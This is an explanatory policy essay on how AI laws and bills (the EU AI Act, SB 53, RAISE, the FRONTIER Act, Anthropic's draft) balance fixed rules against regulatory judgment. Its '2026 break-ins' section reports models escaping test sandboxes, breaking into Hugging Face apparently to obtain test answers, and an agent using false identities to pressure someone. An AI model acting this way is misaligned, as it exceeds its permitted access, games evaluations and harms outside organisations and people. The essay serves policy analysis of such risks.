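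They compare management-based regulation to a leash, which lets a dog explore but requires a person to keep hold of the other end. A developer would have to record what its system is for, identify how it might fail, have testers attack it, and monitor it after release. The developer would then correct any problems it found and repeat the process. Regulators or outside auditors could inspect the records and the plan. Oversight would be tighter for a system that could do more damage or had already gone wrong. To decide whether a system needs this kind of regulation at all, they suggest first asking whether society would regulate a person who did the same job.

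Coglianese and Crum illustrate the idea with a fatal crash in Arizona in 2018. The software in a self-driving test car detected a woman crossing a dark road 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but did not classify her consistently. The backup driver was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's safety plan might have asked for more testing at night. A bright-line rule requiring a night-time pedestrian test could have had the same effect, but only if a regulator had thought of it beforehand. A planning duty requires the company to look for such gaps itself.

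However, the regulator then depends on the company's own account of its risks. A company may not look hard for them, or may describe what it finds in reassuring terms. Coglianese and Crum acknowledge that some organisations will "go through the motions", and they want audits to prevent this, but they leave open who should audit and how much auditors should see. Hartzog's complaint about box-checking also applies here.

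Some evidence suggests that planning duties work in other fields. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found less toxic air pollution in American states with pollution-planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to plan for hazards. But a meat inspector can send a sample to a laboratory without relying on the company's paperwork. To do the same for AI, an inspector would need access to the model and enough computing power and skill to test it. A law that required plans without giving anyone that access would be less useful, because regulators would have to rely on the developer's paperwork.

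Targeted rules can supplement a management duty. For example, a regulation might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis helpline when a user asks how to harm himself. Coglianese and Crum see no conflict between such a rule and their broader approach, because the risk is specific and the right response is fairly clear.

### Trust, capacity and predictable enforcement

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) tried a version of this approach in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Among other things, it told banks and insurers to treat customers fairly and expected them to work out how. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, examined what such a system needs to work. The regulator must communicate its goals clearly and enforce them predictably. Companies must want to do more than the minimum, and each side must trust the other. People must also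 not be too quick to go to court, a condition Black thought especially relevant to the United States.

Trust is the most difficult of these conditions to meet. A regulator can build it by working closely with companies, but Black argued that the system cannot operate unless much of it already exists. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, by Accountable Tech and its partners, starts from distrust of the industry. If that distrust is justified, principles are a poor way to regulate AI companies.

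Uncertainty causes problems even for companies that want to comply. Black noted that a company unsure what officials will accept may become very cautious or copy its competitors, and so lose the flexibility that principles were meant to give it. Consultants encouraged this by selling similar compliance systems to many financial firms. The FSA also hinted at its expectations in speeches and policy papers, which compliance officers and lawyers searched for changes in its approach.

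Regulators can apply a vaguely worded rule as a precise one. The written rules of AIM, the London Stock Exchange's junior market, did not say what proportion of its shares a company had to offer to the public, but the exchange expected at least 10 percent, and AIM's regular participants knew this. In a less close-knit industry, newcomers would have to guess at a threshold that insiders knew, which supports the complaint that vague duties favour whoever has the best advisers.

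Enforcement can be uneven for political reasons. British firms sold unsuitable personal pensions for years before the regulator of the time ordered them to review their past sales. The order relied on broad duties to know the customer and give suitable advice, and critics accused the regulator of changing the rules retroactively. The regulator had enough political support to go ahead, but Black observed that one with weaker backing might have avoided the fight. Regulators with detailed rules can also be timid, and critics have called enforcement by Canadian securities regulators lax even though they had such rules. But detailed rules do help an inspector who faces a reluctant company, because a specified fire door size leaves less to argue about than a requirement for "a safe system of work".

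A company may also treat breaking a principle as a business risk. Its managers can estimate how likely the regulator is to disagree with their interpretation and how much a penalty would cost, then decide to take the chance. Black found the same temptation under detailed rules but thought principles might make it stronger. Supporters of fixed penalties also want companies to calculate the cost of a breach, but they would object that a principle lets managers choose the figures that suit them.

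After the global financial crisis, Black (2010) wrote in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation* that the reputation of principles-based regulation "has taken a severe battering", but that "Detailed rules did not fare much better". Ford (2010), in *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, concluded more narrowly that principles are risky without an effective regulatory presence behind them. The crisis is therefore weak evidence for bright-line rules and stronger evidence against adopting principles before hiring supervisors.

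Schuett and colleagues urged governments to build up expertise quickly and suggested that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Governments could require developers to submit a safety case before releasing a new model, and outside experts could help officials assess it. These measures would make the regulator less dependent on what developers tell it. But officials in developers' offices would also be in daily contact with the people they supervise, which is one way regulators come to see things as the industry does.

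*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* argues that governments should give officials this kind of discretion only if no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials such power, and supervision could achieve it. The article concludes that supervising frontier AI developers meets these conditions. That may be right in general, but whether supervision could succeed depends on the agency. It is hard to be confident that the FTC could do so, for example, after Khan's warning about the president's control of it.

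### Finding the rules through lawsuits

Black's preference for restraint in going to court is in tension with one of the main American arguments for case-by-case enforcement. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, sees lawsuits over defective products as a way to find out what the rules should be. Robert Califf, then head of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had said that large language models needed regulation and that the leading companies agreed, but even they had few good ideas about how to do it. Sharkey took this as a reason to use liability in the meantime.

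When injured people sue, their cases bring out evidence of what went wrong and what might have prevented it, and courts try different remedies. Regulators can then turn the approaches that work best into uniform rules. Sharkey calls liability a "transitional" system because it produces the knowledge regulators need to write sensible requirements in advance.

Uncertain liability can also worry companies before anyone wins a case. During arguments in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a Supreme Court case about recommendation algorithms, Google's lawyer said she was worried about product liability claims but not defamation claims. Sharkey considered this the most telling moment of the hearing. It is slight evidence against the idea that managers ignore penalties they cannot calculate, though a lawyer's worry does not show that a company will spend money on safety.

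Sharkey's historical example is hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, in which energy companies pump fluid into rock at high pressure to release oil and gas. When the practice was new, nobody knew how much it would contaminate groundwater or harm people's health. Sharkey argues that it was almost impossible to write good rules in advance and that hasty ones might have held back innovation. Thomas Merrill, a law professor whose comments Sharkey reports, added that many of the feared risks never materialised. But this makes fracking a rather easy case for waiting, and we can learn little from it about technologies whose feared harms do occur.

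Medical devices are a closer comparison. The FDA's traditional approval process assesses a device at one point in time, but some AI devices keep changing as they learn from use. As The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* explains, each change would need a separate submission under that process, so the FDA has been moving towards monitoring devices after they go on sale. Sharkey wants lawsuits to continue alongside that monitoring.

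In *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court held that a medical device's approval through the FDA's full review blocks most product liability claims under state law. Sharkey would let a claim go ahead if it revealed a risk that the agency had not weighed when it approved the device. Manufacturers would then have a good reason to tell the FDA about risks early, because approval would protect them only from claims over risks the agency had considered. The same arrangement could make AI developers more candid with a regulator that has to rely on what they disclose.

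Before regulators can learn from a lawsuit, somebody usually has to be hurt. This may be tolerable for frequent, limited harms, such as a chatbot's bad dietary advice, because early cases can protect many later users, but it is not for a harm that might kill thousands of people the first time. Companies can also settle claims privately, and the regulator may then learn very little.

Mandatory incident reporting would reduce the delay. Coglianese and Crum suggest a central reporting system for AI, and point to the anonymous reports of dangerous behaviour by pilots that American aviation officials accept. A developer whose agent tried and failed to break into another company's computers would have to report the attempt. Regulators could use such reports to begin drafting a rule before anyone had suffered an injury they could sue over.

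## Laws and bills that fix the trigger and leave the consequence to judgment

The AI laws now in force and the leading bills in the US Congress mostly combine Russell's fixed lines with the broad duties that Schuett and colleagues recommend. They usually state exactly which companies they cover and which documents those companies must publish, but they are much less exact about how much danger is too much. They hardly ever fix the penalty for a breach.

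The numbers in these laws can make them look more precise than they are. A threshold such as "trained with more than 10²⁶ operations" determines who must obey the law but not what counts as breaking it, so a law with a precise threshold can still have a vague trigger.

### The EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans certain practices, and the bans have applied since February 2025. A few are close to bright lines. Nobody may build a facial recognition database by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security camera footage, and employers may not use AI to infer their workers' emotions except for medical or safety reasons. Other bans need more judgment. Manipulative techniques, for example, are illegal only if they materially distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

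Authorities set the fine for each breach of the EU AI Act's prohibitions after considering how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, whether it was intentional and several other factors. The maximum is €35 million or 7 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €1.4 billion. The Act sets no minimum. The ban on scraping facial images has a fixed trigger but leaves the fine to judgment, while the ban on manipulation leaves both to judgment.

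The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applications or score people for credit, have vaguer triggers. Providers must reduce the remaining risk until it is "judged to be acceptable" and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. European standards bodies are supposed to turn these phrases into technical standards. Providers that meet those standards are presumed to comply, as under Germany's noise rules.

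This arrangement has already delayed the law. In 2026, European lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules after the standards bodies did not finish in time and companies complained about the burden. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), the rules for systems such as recruitment and credit scoring tools will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. When a legislature passes a vague requirement and relies on a committee to make it precise, enforcement may have to wait for the committee.

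The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual steps of arithmetic) poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold. Crossing the threshold brings extra duties to test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but it isn't an offence. Officials must judge whether the provider has reduced the risks enough, and if it hasn't, they choose a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

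Officials can also choose among measures against the product itself. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system, and they can demand changes to a high-risk system even if it complies with the Act. The Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that refuses. A separate law, the Product Liability Directive, covers compensation for injured people.

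The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It first used them on 1 September, when, as Mills reported, it sent more than 30 companies requests for information about safety, security and copyright. This is a cautious start and gives little indication of how large the fines will be.

The 2026 amendments also required the Commission to set out how its AI unit, the AI Office, will conduct cases about AI systems, as distinct from models. The draft rules cover an accused company's access to the evidence in the case file, and limitation periods, after which the Commission can no longer act. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports both, but asks for stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Rules like these make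 it harder to use discretion unfairly, but they won't help a company predict its fine.

### State laws in California and New York

*California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (Faegre Drinker, 2025) summarises California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law that covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks (Alston & Bird). They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days.

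An official can check most of these duties without knowing much about AI, for example by seeing whether the company published the required document. The size of the penalty is a matter of judgment, because it depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue for it.

SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow its own framework. If a company promises in its framework not to release any model that scores above a certain level on a test of biological weapons knowledge, releasing such a model would break state law. The company has in effect set its own bright-line rule, much as an American meat plant sets its own limits for each stage of production.

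However, the company can redraw the line as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. This is a serious weakness if *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* is right that, in the past two years, all three of the top companies have weakened their safety promises or found ways around them. The paper is from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants the government to set the standards instead.

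New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 would also have applied a legal standard to the product itself, by forbidding developers to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

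Illinois has since passed a similar law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found the same main elements in all three states' laws: safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections. A company can meet all these requirements and still sell a dangerous model, as long as it describes the danger honestly and follows its published framework.

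### The federal bills

None of the federal proposals has become law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that no AI bill had reached the House floor. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

The most detailed is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like SB 53, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It then sorts developers by size:

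- A "large" developer has had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it, register with the government and hire an outside auditor every year.
- A "very large" developer has had revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. It must also hire an "independent verification organization", a private body with a government licence, to assess whether its safety measures are adequate.

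The test of adequacy leaves a great deal to judgment. A developer's measures are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and probability of each. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model will probably save 10,000 lives through better medicine and has a 1 percent chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives, so the model could pass. Another verifier might put the chance at 20 percent, which would raise the expected loss to 20,000 lives, and the model would fail.

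The bill itself sets no penalty for failing this test. A very large developer can owe up to $1 million a day if it doesn't hire a verifier, give it access, publish its reports or reply to its recommendations. The reply must describe what the developer has done or intends to do. Regulations under the bill could require corrective action in some circumstances.

Under the bill, a verifier must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours if it finds that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary "may" then issue an emergency order suspending or restricting the model, including its use inside the company. Violating the order carries a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

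The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from one of several causes, such as help with a weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or a model that evades control. An "imminent" catastrophic risk is one that is "present or impending". Read literally, this could describe a present risk of a disaster that may be years away. A Secretary could therefore stop a model much earlier than the word "imminent" suggests, though a timid one could insist on waiting until the disaster was close.

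*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* argues that the bill does too little to establish the office that would make these judgments, and the bill's text supports that criticism. A single line among the definitions creates the post of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the regulations and license the verifiers. Schuett and colleagues would give regulators this much discretion only alongside a serious effort to build up their expertise.

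#### A duty of care in the Senate

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, spent the late summer negotiating a different bill. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the bill would make technology companies responsible for designing safe AI products. This duty of care would resemble the negligence test, but the government could enforce it before anyone was hurt. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) added that the Secretary of Commerce might be able to demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

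Under the draft Senate bill, the government could also block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had neither published a text nor settled how much power the government would have. On the reported terms, both the trigger and the consequence are open. The draft was one of the least specific proposals, but Semafor called it the only viable option for passing a law before 2027.

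A coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to the Senate on 16 September to ask for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government rather than AI companies. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), the groups also asked for compulsory independent audits and opposed replacing strong state laws with weaker federal ones. They did not say whether the standards should be exact. A duty of care would meet their request if an agency, rather than the developer, decided what care required.

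#### Daily penalties

Two other Senate bills rely on daily fines. Democrats Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the first, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, on 24 September. Mills reports that it would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The board's standards would determine how precise the trigger is. By early October the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

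Warner also sponsored the second bill, which PolicyRisk describes in *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. If it did not, it could face a fine of "not less than" $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. The law firm King & Spalding notes in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* that the attorney general would first have to give the company notice and seven days to comply.

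This duty is fairly close to a bright-line rule with a known penalty, since the trigger is a date and the fine has a minimum, though no fixed amount. But the bill fines the developer for failing to hand over the model, and sets no such penalty for what the NSA might find in it.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and involved more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the numbers match those in California's law.

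This trigger is only partly a bright line. The government would be acting before the disaster, so it would have to predict the harm rather than count deaths. The draft's numbers fix how bad the predicted harm must be but, as reported, not how likely it must be.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model has a 2 percent chance of helping someone kill 1,000 people with a virus within the next year. A thousand deaths is well over the limit of 50, but somebody must still decide whether a 2 percent chance makes the risk foreseeable and whether "within the next year" is imminent. Reasonable people could disagree about both, just as they could about whether the risk of a plane crash is "unreasonable".

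Under the draft, the evaluator would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. The department would then have to decide whether to act and, if it did, ask a federal court to block the model. A judge would decide whether the risk met the test. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

The draft therefore requires two people to exercise judgment before anything happens to the model, and either can refuse, while the FRONTIER Act requires only one. The Secretary's order would take effect as soon as the developer received it, and the developer would normally have to wait for a final order before going to court. If the risk was real, the public could still use the model for weeks longer under the draft, unless the judge granted a temporary injunction.

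#### The objections

Critics thought the draft was worse than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc reports that Shakeel Hashim, writing for the publication Transformer, found it weaker mainly because it would make a model much harder to block and would let evaluators certify themselves instead of meeting government standards. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

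The objection about evaluators is a good one, but it partly applies to the FRONTIER Act too. Under both proposals the developer could hire and pay its own evaluator, who would then have a reason to go easy on it. The FRONTIER Act counters this by requiring a licence that the government can revoke, but only for the verifiers of very large developers. The auditors whom other large developers hire each year need only "demonstrated competence". The bill also protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which removes another reason to be strict.

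The objection about blocking is stronger, but the president can't dismiss a federal judge over a decision he dislikes, as he can a Secretary of Commerce. This matters because in June 2026, according to ARI, the Trump administration effectively restricted the release of Anthropic's most powerful models, known as the Mythos class, and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which amounted to a licensing scheme without a law behind it. Anthropic therefore has a commercial interest in making such orders difficult, but its argument that somebody other than the president's appointees should check them is fair.

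A legislature could preserve judicial review without delaying a suspension. It could let the Secretary suspend a model immediately, then require the government to justify the suspension to a judge within, say, ten days. The FRONTIER Act only partly does this, because its first hearing is before the Secretary or an officer the Secretary chooses.

Anthropic's draft would also have overridden (or "preempted") state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety and civil rights. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover almost exactly the first three subjects. The FRONTIER Act would preempt state law in the same three areas, though its phrase "new substantive obligations" leaves room to argue that existing duties would survive. The main objection to Anthropic's draft is therefore that states would give up their laws in exchange for a federal power that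 the government would find hard to use.

#### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told lawmakers that it would rewrite its wording on preemption, which it called "not precise enough." This answered one objection but not the critics' two main ones, which were about evaluators and blocking.

In a statement quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), the company also defended the bill, saying it "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework". But that framework, which the company had summarised in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, is firmer than the bill. It would let the government block or deter models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm", even if the harm was not imminent. It would tie fines to a company's worldwide revenue, increase them for repeated violations, and cover a fourth danger, AI that automates the development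 of more AI. It also says Congress should preempt state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework.

Anthropic could reply that the framework lets lawmakers start with a lighter approach and tighten it later. That is reasonable for enforcement, but it is hard to reconcile with preempting state laws at the start.

In November, Dario Amodei published a broader outline for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It lists five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and government control over the pace of development. The speed limit might require a developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Inspectors could easily count the days, but they would first have to agree on what makes one model "much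 stronger" than another.

Amodei now wrote that federal law should mainly set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for negligence under existing law, even if they complied with an AI statute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed on both points but would allow only the narrowest preemption of state law. These principles address some of the critics' objections from October, but they are only principles. A company can support federal minimums in an essay while its lobbyists negotiate over how strict they should be.

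### Who chooses the consequence

The table sorts the main provisions by whether the law fixes the trigger and the consequence or leaves them to judgment.

| | Consequence fixed | Consequence left to judgment |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger fixed** | FRONTIER Act: $10,000 a day for a large developer that operates a frontier model without registering | EU ban on indiscriminate face scraping; missing reports under SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act; Warner's NSA access duty, apart from its minimum fine |
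| **Trigger left to judgment** | FRONTIER Act: loss of licence for a verifier whose methods have become obsolete | EU requirements for high-risk systems; FRONTIER Act emergency orders; Senate duty of care; Anthropic's draft |

The Schatz-Warner bill could go in either row of the right-hand column, depending on what its board wrote.

The FRONTIER Act would fix few consequences in advance. The only penalty it sets for developers is for failing to register. A developer that went unregistered for three years would owe about $11 million, roughly 1 percent of the minimum AI spending that qualifies a company as large, and an attorney general would still have to decide to collect it. The only business that the bill would automatically remove from the market is a verifier. A developer whose model failed a verifier's assessment could keep selling unless the Secretary intervened.

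Supporters of this mixture say it can keep up with the technology. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for not "baking detailed technical standards into law" and for leaving licensed verifiers to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. If the tests improve, verifiers can use the new ones without waiting for Congress.

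That is a good argument for an open trigger. The argument for an open consequence is that officials can match it to the danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could restrict a model for only some users or purposes. If a model gave dangerous help with viruses, the Secretary might block its answers on that subject for the general public while hospitals continued to use it for other work. An automatic withdrawal would take the model away from everyone, so officials might hesitate to find a breach, as they might under Russell's rule on defamation. A milder remedy may therefore protect people better, because officials would be more willing to use it.

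But officials who are free to choose the consequence can also decide to do nothing. ARI says that penalties "cannot be subject to political whims" and that Congress must direct an agency to impose them. The FRONTIER Act leaves the most important decision to a member of the president's cabinet, who "may" stop a dangerous model but "shall" lift the order once the danger has passed. The Secretary must give written reasons for a final order, but need not explain a decision to do nothing after a verifier reports an imminent catastrophe.

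A developer in that position has an incentive to lobby the Commerce Department. The precise definitions at the beginning of the bill, stated in operations, dollars and deaths, would not prevent this, because they limit when the Secretary can act but never require the Secretary to act.

Congress could reduce this problem without making withdrawal automatic. It could require the Secretary to decide within a few days of a verifier's warning and to give Congress written reasons for any refusal. It could also set minimum fines, as Warner's bill does for withholding a model from the NSA, and let officials increase them in serious cases. ARI's own conditions are about as strict, calling for "appropriate" penalties and a "clearly defined procedure" for restricting a model that poses "substantial risks". An official would still have to decide what those adjectives meant.

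## Can the law define an unsafe AI system in advance?

An official who has to decide whether a model poses "substantial risks" is doing work that a legislature could have tried to do beforehand. Kaplow (1992) analyzes when it is cheaper to do that work early. Somebody has to figure out what the law requires under either a rule or a standard, but the choice between them affects who does it and how often.

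Under a rule, lawmakers decide once, in advance, what the law requires. They hold hearings, consult experts and argue over the drafting, so rules cost more to write. Under a standard, they skip most of this, but every company that wants to comply must pay lawyers and engineers to predict what a court will require, and the court must work out the answer when a dispute arises. Standards therefore cost more to follow and to judge, and these costs recur with every decision and case. Rules are cheaper overall when the same situation comes up often. If every dry cleaner in a country throws away the same solvent, it makes sense to decide in advance how they must do it. If one laboratory makes an unusual compound once, it is cheaper to wait and let a court decide if a dispute arises.

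When legal advice is expensive, however, some companies guess instead of buying it, so a vague law leads to bad conduct as well as legal fees. But a court's first decision under a standard may settle the question for everyone, which reduces the advantage of a rule.

Here is an invented example. A precise rule on testing AI models costs $9 million more to write than a general duty to test them properly. Each year it saves 20 firms $180,000 apiece in advice, which comes to $3.6 million. It also saves $900,000 in each of two cases, which comes to $1.8 million. The total saving is $5.4 million a year, or $450,000 a month, so the rule pays for itself after 20 months. In general:

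years to break even = extra cost of writing ÷ (firms × advice saved per firm + cases × cost saved per case)

A bright-line rule that is obsolete after one year saves $5.4 million but costs $9 million, a net loss of $3.6 million. A rule that lasts three years has a net gain of $7.2 million. If lawmakers can keep the rule current for $2 million a year after the first year, it breaks even during the third.

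These sums leave out the cost of errors. Suppose the rule's over- and under-inclusion costs the public $3 million a year more than the errors courts would make under the standard. The annual gain falls to $2.4 million, and the rule takes 45 months to pay for itself. If the extra errors cost more than $5.4 million a year, the rule never pays for itself. For a product that might kill thousands of people, errors could easily cost far more than legal advice, so how accurately the rule separates safe products from unsafe ones matters more than anything else in the formula.

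### When only the company knows the cost

Kaplow's analysis assumes that the cost of taking precautions is public information. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) drops that assumption. Its example is the capital that banks must hold, but the model applies to any required level of care.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a precaution is worth $50 million to the public and costs a developer either $20 million or $100 million, and only the developer knows which. The regulator wants a low-cost developer to take the precaution and a high-cost one to skip it. Under a rule, the regulator has to decide based on the expected cost. If it puts the chance of low costs at 60 percent, the expected cost is $52 million and it should not require the precaution. If it puts the chance at 70 percent, the expected cost falls to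 $44 million and it should require the precaution.

Under a standard, the regulator announces only that it expects due care. It then watches what companies do and sets a requirement that all of them must meet. If there are many small companies, their early choices show roughly how costs vary across the industry, and no single company can shift the requirement. Some companies will have wasted money by doing too much, and others will have to pay to catch up, but the better requirement is often worth these costs.

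A single large company can exploit this arrangement by not taking a precaution at first, even though its costs are low. Suppose the precaution would cost the company $20 million now but $55 million later. The later cost is more than the public would gain, so a regulator that weighs costs against benefits will excuse the company, as the company expected. Kotowski and colleagues call this a "credibility crisis" for strict standards. A rule avoids this problem because the regulator sets it before the company decides whether to take the precaution.

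Frontier AI is closer to the single bank than to the many small ones. A few very large companies dominate it, and changing an AI system after training and release may be expensive. Both facts favour rules. But the model also favours standards when the regulator is very unsure about costs, as AI regulators are. And it assumes that the regulator knows how much good the precaution does and enforces its rules perfectly, neither of which is true of AI. The model is most useful as a warning about timing. A regulator that relies on a duty of care should look at a developer's plans before training, because by release the developer can say it is too late to change much.

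### The 2026 break-ins

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered other organisations' computer systems without permission while testers were measuring the models' hacking ability. These incidents are a good test of any proposed bright-line rule because lawmakers wrote or proposed most of the rules before the companies disclosed the incidents.

OpenAI's case became public first, in July. The company had turned off some safeguards to test what its models could do, and ran the models in an isolated environment with one indirect connection to the outside. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that connection, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials,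 but no evidence of tampering with public models.

Anthropic then searched its own records and described break-ins at three organisations in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth incident in August. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The same contractor, Irregular, had built the tests, and it was also running the tests in which a Meta model escaped its test environment, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026). *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reported that Google's models had entered three companies' systems in May, also during tests by Irregular. Google confirmed this only in September, after a newspaper had published the story.

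Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models access to the internet, and some of them took harmful action against real people and organisations. One created false identities to pressure someone.

### Compute thresholds

A legislature that sets a bright-line rule years in advance needs something easy to measure. Training compute is attractive because a developer can estimate how many operations a training run will take before it starts. The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and the Californian threshold of 10²⁶ only determine which developers have extra duties, but both are based on the idea that more compute means more danger.

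This is roughly right among models built with similar methods, but the relationship changes as methods improve. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range of about 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months reduces the requirement tenfold in about 27 months. A developer could then use 10²⁵ operations to match a model that once needed 10²⁶, and a law with its threshold at 10²⁶ would not cover the new model.

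Training compute is an imperfect measure of a model's ability. An early example was V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Training compute is usually estimated as six operations for each active parameter (a learned number in use) and each unit of training text. V3 had 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion units of text, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek used V3 to build R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American models of early 2025 in mathematics and programming. Epoch AI, a research group, later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an older and generally weaker model. A count of training operations also doesn't include the computing time a model uses to answer a question, which can improve its ability.

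Governor Gavin Newsom of California made a similar objection when he vetoed an earlier AI bill. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security".

A fixed threshold also becomes more over-inclusive as computing gets cheaper, because more companies cross it with models that are no longer near the frontier. Anthropic's June 2026 framework deals with this by adding a test of company size. Quartz reported that it would cover a model above 10²⁵ operations only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The test spares small companies, but it would also exempt one whose model was dangerous.

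Compute thresholds would probably have covered the large developers involved in the break-ins, but they could not have shown that a test environment had an open connection. A threshold is therefore a poor definition of an unsafe system. It is an easy way to decide whom a regulator should watch, provided that the regulator can add models below it and has to review the number every year or so.

### Harm thresholds

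Deaths and financial damage are closer to what lawmakers care about than the number of computing operations, but a rule that applies before release requires someone to predict those harms, as under Anthropic's leaked draft. The developer has the best evidence but also the least incentive to look for it, while an official outside the company would have to rely on tests.

Clean tests are weak evidence about rare failures. If a model passes n independent tests in a row, we can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. It takes about 3,000 clean tests to rule out a failure rate above one in 1,000, and about 3 million to rule out a rate above one in a million. These figures assume that the tests resemble real use.

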